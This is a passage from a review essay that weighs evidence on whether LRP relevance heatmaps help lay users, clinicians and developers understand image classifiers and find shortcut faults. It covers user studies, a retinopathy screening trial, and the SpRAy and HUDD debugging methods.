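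The researchers asked 35 people with little experience of generative AI, mostly students, to try the website. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at an average of 1.97 before using the website and 3.83 afterwards.

The rise was large, but it is weak evidence about LRP because the website also offered written explanations, a step-by-step animation and a gallery of pictures from similar prompts, and no comparison group used it without relevance scores. Nobody tested whether participants could predict the effect of changing a word. They rated the plots and graphs 3.77 for ease of understanding, the lowest rating for any part of the website.

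Self-ratings are particularly suspect here because participants' ratings of confidence and clarity matched their performance poorly in the border experiment. The same mismatch appeared in the 2025 CUE experiment by Labarta and colleagues, where participants were fairly confident but judged outputs at close to chance level.

### What the studies jointly show

Together, these experiments give little support to premise 4, the claim that people read LRP heatmaps correctly and form an accurate idea of how the network behaves. People notice the regions the heatmaps mark, but they have much more trouble working out why those regions mattered or what the network will do next.

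The best result for LRP against a group without heatmaps is the small gain of 5.6 percentage points with cats and horses. Part of that gain may not come from the relevance scores, since people might look at examples more carefully simply because there are coloured marks on them. The experiment had no control for this effect. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes forward-prediction experiments with 1,150 participants that included one. One group saw explanations, another saw none, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the network.

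The mix of test cases also matters, because people tend to expect a network to be right and could score well in a study with few errors just by assuming so. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), which included LRP among nine methods, avoided this by choosing texts so that half had been misclassified. For safety work, results on the errors matter most and should appear separately from the overall average.

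LRP's poor results may instead be due to the rules the experiments used. The cat and horse experiment used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, while the guessing game, the border experiment and the X-ray experiment used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that both rules can mix relevance until heatmaps for different classes look alike. Participants may therefore have struggled because the heatmaps were uninformative, and a better rule might have helped them.

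That possibility only partly reassures anyone recommending LRP today. LRP's developers chose the positive-only rule for two of these experiments, and Mertes and colleagues chose it because Montavon's group had recommended it. A hospital that followed the same advice would get the same kind of heatmap. None of the experiments compared two propagation rules with the same readers and network, which would be a fairly easy way to find out how much of the problem comes from the heatmaps.

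The results for CRP and counterfactual images suggest that people need to know what a network detected as well as where. Both methods provide more of that information than a single heatmap does, but neither experiment tested whether people then made better decisions themselves, which premise 5 requires.

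## Clinicians: what specialists do with LRP heatmaps

Specialists have an advantage over the students and online workers in most heatmap experiments. A heatmap shows which areas were relevant to a network's output, but not what the network detected there. Doctors know what disease looks like in those areas, which might help them fill that gap. This knowledge might also mislead them if they assume that the network responded to the same thing they would have.

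### The retinopathy trial in Mexico

The most direct test comes from an eye hospital in Mexico City. Diabetic retinopathy can blind people unless doctors catch it early, and Mexico has only 2.68 ophthalmologists per 100,000 people. In *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) built a network that sorts photographs of the retina into "referable" (the patient needs to see an ophthalmologist) and "nonreferable". They then ran a randomised trial with 17 doctors. The paper calls them ophthalmologists, but they were residents training as retina specialists, most of them in their third year.

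Each doctor judged 45 photographs, the first 15 without help. For half of the other 30, chosen at random, the doctors saw only the network's answer. For the rest, they saw the answer, a confidence bar, and an LRP heatmap computed with an alpha-beta rule. The researchers compared all the judgements with the majority verdict of three retina specialists.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of referable cases the reader caught, and specificity is the share of nonreferable cases the reader cleared.

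| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Doctors with the network's answer | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Doctors with the answer, confidence bar and heatmap | 91.5% | 79.0% |
| Network alone | 95.2% | 90.0% |

The answer by itself helped doctors. When they also saw the bar and heatmap, they still caught more disease than they did unaided, but their false alarm rate rose to 21%, about twice the rate with the answer only.

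False alarms matter more in real screening than in the trial because fewer patients need a referral. Half the trial's photographs were referable, compared with 7.9% of those on which the researchers first tested the network, most of which came from primary care clinics in California. If 80 out of 1,000 patients needed a referral, then at the trial's rates doctors would needlessly refer about 121 patients when working alone, 98 with the network's answer, and 193 with the answer, bar and heatmap, a difference that would matter in a country short of ophthalmologists.

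Over-reliance can't explain most of these false alarms. The network wrongly flagged about 10% of nonreferable photographs, so doctors who accepted every answer would have had a false alarm rate of about 10%. Their actual rate was 21%. Unless they got unusually difficult photographs, they must have overruled a correct answer from the network on at least 11% of the nonreferable ones.

The heatmap may have prompted them to do this. It coloured the pixels that counted towards "referable", and a healthy retina can have some of those too. Böhle and colleagues saw the same thing in brain scans, where healthy people had some relevance for Alzheimer's disease because the network gave virtually everyone a score above zero. A doctor who sees a yellow patch on a healthy retina could easily take it for a lesion. The confidence bar may also have contributed, since a doctor who sees that the network's confidence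 is low may refer the patient to be safe. Some of the doctors said afterwards that the heatmaps were useful and the bar was confusing.

The trial can't settle this, because the bar and the heatmap always appeared together. It separates their joint effect from the effect of the prediction, which the doctors saw in both assisted conditions. The comparison with unaided work is weaker because every doctor worked alone first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference.

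The numbers are also small. Doctors with the heatmap made about 29 false alarms on 136 nonreferable photographs, compared with about 13 on 121 with only the network's answer. If all the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40, but they weren't independent, because each doctor made several. Noriega and colleagues report a significance test only for the gain in sensitivity from the network's answer (p = 0.05).

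A different propagation rule might have worked better. The network was based on VGG, and Sixt and colleagues found that alpha-beta rules can mix relevance in a network of that family so much that the heatmap contains little information about the class.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs first without help, then with the network's answer and confidence, and then with boxes around the most important regions as well. This later study has a cleaner design because its last step adds only the boxes. However, the boxes come from a network designed to be interpretable, not from LRP, and three of the six ophthalmologists were co-authors. Repeating this Mexican trial with LRP heatmaps instead of boxes would take little extra work.

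### Brain scans and dementia

Böhle and colleagues hoped that LRP would make a network's diagnoses more useful to doctors. Suppose a network reports an 89% probability of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor can't base treatment on that number alone. If an LRP heatmap also shows that the relevance lies in the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, the doctor can make "a much more informed decision". They also hoped that differences between patients' heatmaps might reveal subtypes of the disease. In one patient whom the network confidently classified as having Alzheimer's, the relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe, while in another it lay largely in frontal areas.

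Among correctly classified patients, LRP tended to assign more relevance to the hippocampus when it was smaller (a correlation of −0.56), so the heatmaps track anatomy to some degree.

The same study also found that when the network wrongly classified healthy people as having Alzheimer's disease, the relevance was weaker than in real patients but fell in generally the same areas. A doctor who checks whether the hippocampus is red would therefore be reassured even when the diagnosis is wrong. The fainter colour could serve as a warning, but only if the software uses one colour scale for all patients rather than rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum.

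More recently, researchers asked doctors what they thought of such maps. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, trained a network to separate healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, and computed LRP maps of their scans. They combined the relevance in each brain region with the region's volume and the thickness of the cortex, and used the result to produce three further kinds of explanation:

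- a group-level explanation, which placed the patient among people who mostly stayed stable or among people who mostly declined
- an example-based explanation, which showed how the ten most similar people had fared over up to six years
- a short text that listed the abnormal regions.

They then interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about these explanations. The radiologists found the relevance heatmaps of limited use because their job is to describe findings region by region, which a heatmap doesn't do. They preferred the text. The neurologists liked the group-level explanation and wanted no more than three to five key facts. They thought the examples could help persuade patients to exercise or stop smoking, but worried about frightening them. They also wanted the system to show its level of certainty.

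These are opinions from six people, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the neurologists may have favoured explainable AI from the start. The interviews did not measure whether any explanation improved a diagnosis. Still, the radiologists' objection to LRP itself is specific and credible.

The text they preferred mentions a region only if its relevance and its anatomical measurements all differ by more than two standard deviations from what is normal for a healthy person of the same age and sex. This keeps the text short, but it also omits any region with normal anatomy that the network relied on, and a faulty network might rely on such a region. The text resembles a radiologist's report partly because the software removes whatever wouldn't belong in one, which makes the text more plausible but somewhat less faithful to what the network relied on.

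### Five gastroenterologists

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025), Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, including Samek and Lapuschkin, asked five specialists to compare several explanations of a network that labels images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. One was concept relevance propagation (CRP), which splits an LRP heatmap into a separate one for each pattern the network detects. The study did not include ordinary LRP heatmaps. Two other methods describe groups of images. TCAV scores how much a concept chosen in advance, such as "polyp", matters to the network, and prototype maps group similar predictions around typical examples.

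| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CRP heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prototype maps | 4 (one only for developing models) | 0 | 1 |

The doctors found Grad-CAM easy to read. They agreed that CRP gave more information, but several saw this as an obstacle because they wanted explanations during a procedure to be as simple as possible. One valued the extra detail and wanted to combine several methods. Another would use Grad-CAM to find an abnormality and CRP to characterise it. A third wanted no explanations during procedures and thought scientists had more use for them. One suggestion was to merge the CRP heatmaps into a single picture with a different colour for each concept.

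The study collected opinions through a questionnaire, so it can't show which explanation would help a gastroenterologist most. In the experiment with black borders, people rated CRP the least clear of five methods but did far better with it than with any other. The same could be true here. But a doctor guiding an endoscope has much less time than someone answering an online survey, so an explanation that takes a minute to read is of little use to them, however informative.

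One participant warned that doctors tend to check whether the heatmap marks the area they were looking at. If a network reaches the right answer from a different area, the heatmap may lead the doctor to distrust it. Such distrust would fit the extra false alarms in the Mexican trial. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations aren't ready for clinical use but can already help developers.

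### Rejecting wrong outputs

Recommendations for LRP in medicine often assume that a heatmap will help doctors notice when the network is wrong. Testing this requires showing doctors wrong outputs and counting separately how often they accept them, which few researchers do. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome explicitly.

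| Outcome | Studies | Explanations helped | Mixed result | No effect | Explanations did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, mostly self-rated | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations usually made clinicians feel that they understood the system and could trust it. The six studies of safety had mixed results, and both of the favourable ones used explanations designed specifically to prevent over-reliance. In one of the two unfavourable studies, clinicians followed the system 86% of the time even on cases it had misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

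Very little of this evidence is about LRP. The review's table of methods lists LRP in two studies and CRP in one. Its text also discusses the X-ray experiment by Mertes and colleagues, but most of the participants were not clinicians. The study with 86% compliance used rules and SHAP scores. The evidence is also weak overall, because 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

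The favourable results for diagnostic decisions also need checking, because in some of them the benefit came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the network's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. The gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant. In a working emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

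The controlled study closest to LRP used DeepLIFT, the related method from the ventilator study. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to diagnose rare syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. They deliberately included photographs that the network had misclassified, one for each syndrome. The geneticists first diagnosed each photograph unaided, then saw the network's probabilities for it and could change their answer. Thirteen of them, chosen at random, also saw DeepLIFT heatmaps and relevance scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

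| Change after seeing the network's output | Probabilities only | Probabilities and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, network right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Correct diagnoses, network wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, network right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, network wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Wrong outputs misled the doctors about equally often with and without DeepLIFT. When the network was wrong, the doctors' confidence, which they rated on a five-point scale, fell slightly more with DeepLIFT. Sümer and colleagues suggest that the explanations made doctors more critical, though they admit that the uncertainty is large. Even if the effect is real, it did not lead to better answers. The experiment forced the doctors to choose, but in a clinic a doubtful doctor can look for more information about the patient, so the effect might still be useful there.

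Using a heatmap can require very specific knowledge. One photograph showed a patient with Kabuki syndrome, but the network gave a probability of 89.5% for another condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap marked a clue to the right diagnosis, the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic look in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team doubted that many clinicians would know this. The clue was useful mainly to doctors who were already good at recognising the syndrome, and accuracy on this photograph fell further in the DeepLIFT group.

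The geneticists didn't much like the heatmaps either. They rated the heatmaps' usefulness at −0.44 on average on a scale from −2 to +2, and more than a third chose the lowest score. Ud Din and colleagues summarise a study of 31 geneticists, evidently this one, as showing high satisfaction with its explanations. That description fits the ratings for the network's probabilities but not those for the heatmaps.

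An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain why heatmaps do so little to prevent doctors from accepting wrong outputs. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that explanations in the experiment reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not on hard tasks, where they were as complex as the problem. An ophthalmologist can quickly dismiss highlighted camera glare, but judging a highlighted yellow deposit is as hard as the diagnosis itself. Heatmaps should therefore help doctors most with errors that look absurd to a person, and least with errors that a person might also make.

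*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, reports warnings from studies of patient records that badly used explanations can lead doctors to trust AI too little as well as too much. The geneticists mostly trusted wrong outputs too much, while the Mexican residents apparently trusted correct ones too little.

### Radiologists' complaints about other heatmaps

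In two studies from 2025, radiologists harshly judged heatmaps from methods other than LRP. In one, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) had a radiologist with more than ten years of experience score explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explanations mostly scored 0 and often marked clear lung or areas outside the lungs. Only one radiologist scored the explanations, and the researchers had built a competing system.

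In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) showed seven radiologists five heatmaps of muscle scans, computed with the team's own method. The radiologists called the heatmaps too generic, incomplete or off target, and none agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas.

Other groups of professionals have been only slightly more positive about AI explanations. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with an AI system's heatmap 45.8% of the time and agreed with it perfectly 22.2% of the time. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024), the medical professionals surveyed found Grad-CAM more coherent and trustworthy than LIME but had doubts about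 using it in practice.

How far these complaints apply to LRP depends on their cause. The complaint that heatmaps are too broad probably applies least, because Grad-CAM marks only broad regions, whereas LRP assigns relevance to individual pixels. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues cite a comparison in which LRP located the relevant regions more precisely.

Misplaced colour is harder to judge, because either the heatmap or the network may be at fault. In the muscle study, the problem seems to have been the heatmap. Blurring the regions it ranked highest changed the network's output barely more than blurring those it ranked lowest, so a more faithful method could have done better. But if a network uses something outside the lungs, a faithful LRP heatmap will mark that area, and radiologists will dislike it just as much, even though the heatmap is correct and the network is at fault.

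Radiologists are also an imperfect standard. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues asked the seven radiologists to outline the diseased muscle themselves. On a measure of how well each picked out the most important pixels, only two of them agreed with a senior colleague's outlines better than the heatmap did.

The complaint that applies most directly to LRP is that a coloured region doesn't show what is wrong there. The radiologists in the dementia study said much the same about actual LRP maps. Sharper maps wouldn't solve this problem and may even make matters worse. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a heatmap happens to fit clinical intuition. Under the positive-only rule, LRP can produce crisp outlines even after researchers randomise much of the network, so radiologists might stop complaining about the heatmaps without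 having better reason to trust them.

### Drivers, pilots and plant operators

People recommend LRP for transport as well as medicine, but the user studies of LRP mostly use photographs and medical images. None of the experiments by Alqaraawi, Dawoud, Achtibat, Mertes, Labarta, Noriega and their colleagues tested drivers, pilots, train staff or plant operators at work, so the case for using LRP with these groups is based on extrapolation.

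The medical results give little reason to expect that heatmaps would help a driver or a pilot on final approach. Doctors with years of training, who could study a still image, got little or no measurable benefit from heatmaps when they already had the network's prediction. A driver sees a changing scene and may have about a second to look at it. Expertise would not necessarily make up for this. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, qualified radiographers were not significantly more accurate than students, although the qualified group included both new and experienced radiographers.

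Plant operators may find LRP easier to use than radiologists do. A network that monitors a chemical plant often takes sensor readings as its inputs, so each relevance score belongs to a named quantity, such as "pressure in tank 2". This removes much of the difficulty that radiologists have with coloured regions. An operator may also have several minutes to check a gauge before acting. A simulator study could test this idea by giving some operators the network's alarms and others the same alarms with relevance scores. The researchers would plant false alarms and missed faults, then count how often each group accepts a wrong output or overrules a right one.

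## Developers: finding hidden faults before deployment

Unlike doctors and drivers, developers who check a network before release can compute heatmaps for thousands of images and spend a day testing anything odd. LRP's best-known success came from this kind of work.

### The horse and the copyright tag

In their 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier, the same older design that recognised trains by their rails. The classifier, trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs called PASCAL VOC 2007, did well on the test photographs of horses. But in many of the heatmaps, the relevance was on a copyright tag near the edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

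When the researchers then removed the tag from the photographs, the classifier stopped outputting "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the output changed from "car" to "horse".

The tag is a shortcut, also called a Clever Hans feature after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The researchers could not detect this shortcut from the test score because the test photographs also had the tags. They used the heatmaps to decide where to edit, and the edits showed that the classifier depended on the tag.

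Nobody had planted the tag, so this was a real discovery. It was also fairly easy to make, because the tag is small and separate from the horse, and relying on it looks absurd to anyone who sees it highlighted.

### Spectral relevance analysis

The tag was so common that someone looking at ten horse photographs would have seen it in about two. A shortcut present in 1% of images is much harder to find by browsing, because a developer would have to look at about 300 randomly chosen heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

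Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few from each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the clustering in detail. With the final experiment included, the procedure has six steps:

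1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, usually all the images of one class, and shrink the heatmaps to save time.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is.
3. Use the similarities to describe each heatmap by a few numbers.
4. Group the heatmaps by these numbers and plot them as points on a plane.
5. Look at images from each cluster, especially any cluster that nobody expected.
6. Edit the suspicious feature out of some images and into others, and run the network again.

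A common measure of similarity for the second step is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between two heatmaps and σ is a width that the user chooses. Heatmaps half a σ apart have a similarity of 0.88, and heatmaps three σ apart have a similarity of 0.01.

The third step uses the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix, S holds the similarities, and D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give similar heatmaps nearly equal numbers. Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 mark the tag, heatmaps 3 and 4 mark the horse, and the similarities are 0.88 within each pair and 0.01 between the pairs. The first eigenvector gives all four heatmaps the same number, but the second gives them 1, 1, −1 and −1, which separates the tag heatmaps from the horse heatmaps.

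For the horse classifier, one cluster contained horses with riders and another contained hurdles and other riding scenery. Photographs with the tag fell into two clusters, one upright and one wide. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so a shortcut that appears in two places can look like two strategies. A person has to notice that both tag clusters reflect the same shortcut, and decide whether relying on hurdles is acceptable.

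### Tissue slides and chest X-rays

Medical datasets can mislead networks in similar ways. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* tested whether heatmaps expose three faults in networks that detect cancer in tissue images. Several of LRP's developers co-wrote the paper.

| Fault in the data | Effect on the network | What the heatmaps showed |
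|---|---|---|
| The labels of 2,116 images described only the cell in the centre | It did well on similar test images but sometimes missed cancer away from the centre | Relevance concentrated in the centre |
| Every cancer image had a coloured square of 5 × 5 pixels in one corner | It reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square | Relevance on the square |
| The training images included no dead tissue | It mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer | Positive relevance on half of the dead areas examined |

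Training on random crops, so that the labelled cell was no longer always in the centre, improved the AUC by 5%. The coloured square is the most impressive case for LRP. It covered less than 0.1% of the image and was close in colour to stained tissue, so a person could easily overlook it. Other methods that produce fine-grained heatmaps should work as well, according to the paper.

The researchers had created these faults or already knew about them, so they knew what a successful heatmap would look like. They also found one possible fault that they had not set up. When they compared a skin cancer network's heatmaps with a pathologist's labels for 3,961 cells, two of the five test images showed small amounts of positive relevance on lymphocytes, immune cells that can gather in tumours. The network may have learned to treat these cells as a sign of cancer, but this is unconfirmed. The team applied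 the positive-only rule, which can spread relevance widely, in the convolutional layers, and reports no experiment that removed the lymphocytes.

Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia network that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of the lungs. In this 2018 case, poor results on X-rays from other hospitals exposed the problem, so a developer with enough outside data can find such a fault without LRP. But outside data takes time to collect and label, while a heatmap needs only an image the developer already has.

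### Grouping a vision system's errors with HUDD

SpRAy can find a shortcut even when all the outputs are correct. Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (HUDD) starts from the network's errors instead. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed it to help engineers identify which situations cause a vision system to fail. They describe HUDD in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024).

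HUDD applies LRP to every test image that a network got wrong, producing a heatmap of the units' relevance in each layer. For each layer, it rescales the heatmaps, measures the distance between every pair, and merges similar ones into clusters. It then keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster and try to identify what they have in common. For a network that checks whether car seats are occupied, one cluster might show child seats with a bag in them. For a network that tracks a driver's gaze, a cluster might show faces turned so far that one eye is hidden.

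Engineers then carry out an ordinary safety analysis, estimating how often each situation will occur, what harm it could cause and what they can do about it. A bag in a child seat may be common but leads only to a false alarm. A misread gaze could prevent the car from detecting that the driver isn't watching the road. Engineers next supply new unlabelled images. HUDD selects those most likely to cause the same errors and retrains the network once the engineers have labelled them.

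HUDD avoids much of the difficulty people have with heatmaps, because the engineers examine ordinary images and the software compares the relevance scores. It therefore doesn't depend on premise 4, the claim that people read heatmaps correctly. The relevance scores don't have to be very accurate either, as long as errors with the same cause produce similar scores.

### Did relevance find more causes than other features?

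Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of clustering errors from six neural networks designed for cars. They planted known causes of failure by altering images that the networks had classified correctly. For example, they covered drivers' mouths with masks, blurred or darkened pictures, and put unfamiliar objects on the back seat. They counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the images in some cluster shared it.

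The table shows the percentage of planted causes found by three methods: the best one using HUDD's internal heatmaps, the best one using LRP heatmaps of the pixels, and the one the researchers recommend. The recommended method feeds the images on which the network failed to VGG-16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs, and clusters the features it extracts. It uses no relevance scores or data from inside the network that failed.

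| Network's task | HUDD | LRP on pixels | VGG-16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Eyes open or closed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Head position | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Rear seat occupancy | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Steering angle | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Positions of other cars | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 76.7% | 65.0% | 96.7% |

Using relevance heatmaps therefore found fewer causes than comparing what the failed images looked like. The results also varied with the clustering method. The other eight methods that used HUDD's heatmaps found between 4.2% and 37.5% of the causes. None of them was exactly the original HUDD, because the researchers had dropped its clustering algorithm after a preliminary trial.

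Attaoui and colleagues think the heatmaps did worse because they don't capture causes of error that affect the whole image, such as blur, noise or darkness. A network may respond to the mouth in one blurred photograph and to the eyes in another, so the heatmaps differ even though blur caused both errors.

The choice of planted causes probably made this weakness look more important. Of the 29 combinations of network and cause, 24 involved noise, blur, darkness or a shrunken image, all of which affect the whole picture. The other five involved something in one part of the picture, such as a hand or sunglasses. A test with mostly local causes might have favoured relevance.

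The results for naturally occurring errors were closer. For three of the networks, the researchers could infer likely causes, such as a head turned to an angle on the border between two classes, from the settings of the simulator that produced the images. A HUDD-based method produced the purest clusters. On average, 92% of the images in a cluster shared a cause, compared with 87% for the recommended method. But the HUDD-based method found 91% of the causes, while the recommended method found all of them. For safety work, missing a cause is usually worse than a few stray images in a cluster.

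The recommended method produced 174 clusters for the 28 planted causes it found, which is still a lot to inspect. The researchers estimate that inspecting clusters saves 91% of the effort of looking at every failed image, assuming that a cluster takes no longer to inspect than a single image. In an earlier user study, they found that five images from a cluster were enough for people to identify the cause.

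LRP still has a use despite these results, because comparing failed images works only after a network has failed. The horse classifier labelled photographs with the tag correctly, so comparing its errors would not have revealed the tag. Finding it required some information about what the classifier had used.

### Where SpRAy failed in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested how well developers can find and fix shortcuts when they have little data. They used five image collections, including faces, tissue slides and ovarian follicles. For four of them, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. The shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes in one version, and of only one class in the other. They used the follicle images unchanged, which made nine datasets.

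The tissue slides show how dangerous such data can be. Most of the healthy slides came from one hospital and had a pink tint, while most of the cancer slides came from another and were more purple. In the version of the dataset with both classes skewed, the network classified 99% of the validation images correctly, but these had the same imbalance. Its accuracy was 55.3% on a balanced test set, and 9.2% for the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

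The researchers then used SpRAy to sort the images by whether they contained the shortcut. They computed the heatmaps with concept relevance propagation (CRP), the extension of LRP that follows relevance through selected channels. SpRAy gave usable results for only five of the nine datasets. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images where the shortcut was background brightness. It failed on both versions of a task where the network had to recognise blond hair and could use the person's gender as a shortcut.

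The most surprising failure involved a watermark, since SpRAy's original success was finding a copyright tag. Every face in this dataset had a watermark, but it was usually bolder on smiling faces. In the version that gave usable results, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, and only 20% of them belonged there. Delzer and Bender suggest that the pattern was hard to detect because the boldness varied and there were few exceptions.

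On the tissue slides, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few slides instead of by their tint. On the blond hair task, it often grouped them by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planted, which would count in SpRAy's favour, but the researchers couldn't measure this because they had no labels for the new features.

Even the usable results took a lot of work, because automatic clustering almost never gave good labels. The researchers tried many settings and drew most of the clusters by hand. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results. Clear heatmaps didn't guarantee good clusters. Some of the face heatmaps were easy to interpret but produced poor clusters, while poorer-looking heatmaps of the artificial images worked well.

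Sorting the images matters because many methods for correcting a network need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. RR-ClArC, for example, retrains the network with a penalty for responding to the shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't need these labels or use LRP. It alters an image until the network's output changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data.

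The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would score about 50% in the versions where both classes were skewed.

| Dataset and shortcut | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, background brightness (both classes skewed) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
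| Artificial squares, background brightness (one class skewed) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling faces, boldness of watermark (both classes skewed) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tissue slides, tint (one class skewed) | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels made the follicle network worse than the uncorrected one. Wrong labels may not be the only reason, because the validation data contained so few exceptions that the researchers often couldn't tell which corrected network was best.

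CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. Bender helped invent the method, so an independent repetition would be useful. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Developers with a biased dataset would not normally have such a network, so an expert would have to judge many altered images.

### From one revealed fault to a reliable search

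The horse case shows that LRP can reveal a hidden fault, but developers who want to rely on it also need to know how often it does so. Published successes aren't enough to establish that rate, because a team that looks at heatmaps and notices nothing has little to publish and may never learn that it missed a fault. Planted faults are more informative because researchers can count the misses.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network relies on a shortcut, and that SpRAy finds five out of nine shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If SpRAy finds nothing, there is still a 31% chance that the network relies on one. The 50% is made up, and the detection rate is probably too high for a developer who doesn't know what to look for. In an assurance case, finding no shortcuts with SpRAy would therefore be weak evidence that the network has none.

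Whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut also depends on the kind of shortcut. A heatmap can mark the position of a tag or a coloured square, but a tint or a change in contrast affects every pixel. LRP can sometimes still help to detect such shortcuts, since SpRAy separated bright from dark backgrounds well when it used relevance from an inner layer. However, a developer who looked at the ordinary heatmaps might see relevance on the object and conclude that the model had no fault.

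Someone also has to recognise the fault. Anyone can see that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses, but it takes a pathologist to know whether lymphocytes are a legitimate sign of a particular cancer. The experiment with black borders didn't test this kind of recognition, because participants knew which shortcut to look for.

Developers can test a suspicion raised by a heatmap with an experiment. If the heatmap marks the tag, they can remove the tag and see whether the model's output changes. The result would be the same even if the heatmap came from an unfaithful method or a lucky guess. This largely addresses the worry about false alarms, and it is why LRP is easier to justify for developers than for clinicians. It doesn't help with missed faults, because developers only run these experiments on faults they already suspect.

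Some suspicions are also hard to test. Removing a tag is quick, but changing a person's apparent gender or the size of a follicle without altering anything else requires a model that can generate realistic images. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. When CFKD failed to improve one of the tissue networks, Delzer and Bender looked at the altered slides and couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

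Developers can test for common shortcuts without first seeing signs of them in a heatmap. They can change the brightness and tint of every test image, cover the corners, and compare accuracy between hospitals or cameras. These checks work well for the shortcuts that heatmaps are most likely to miss. LRP is more useful for finding local shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for.

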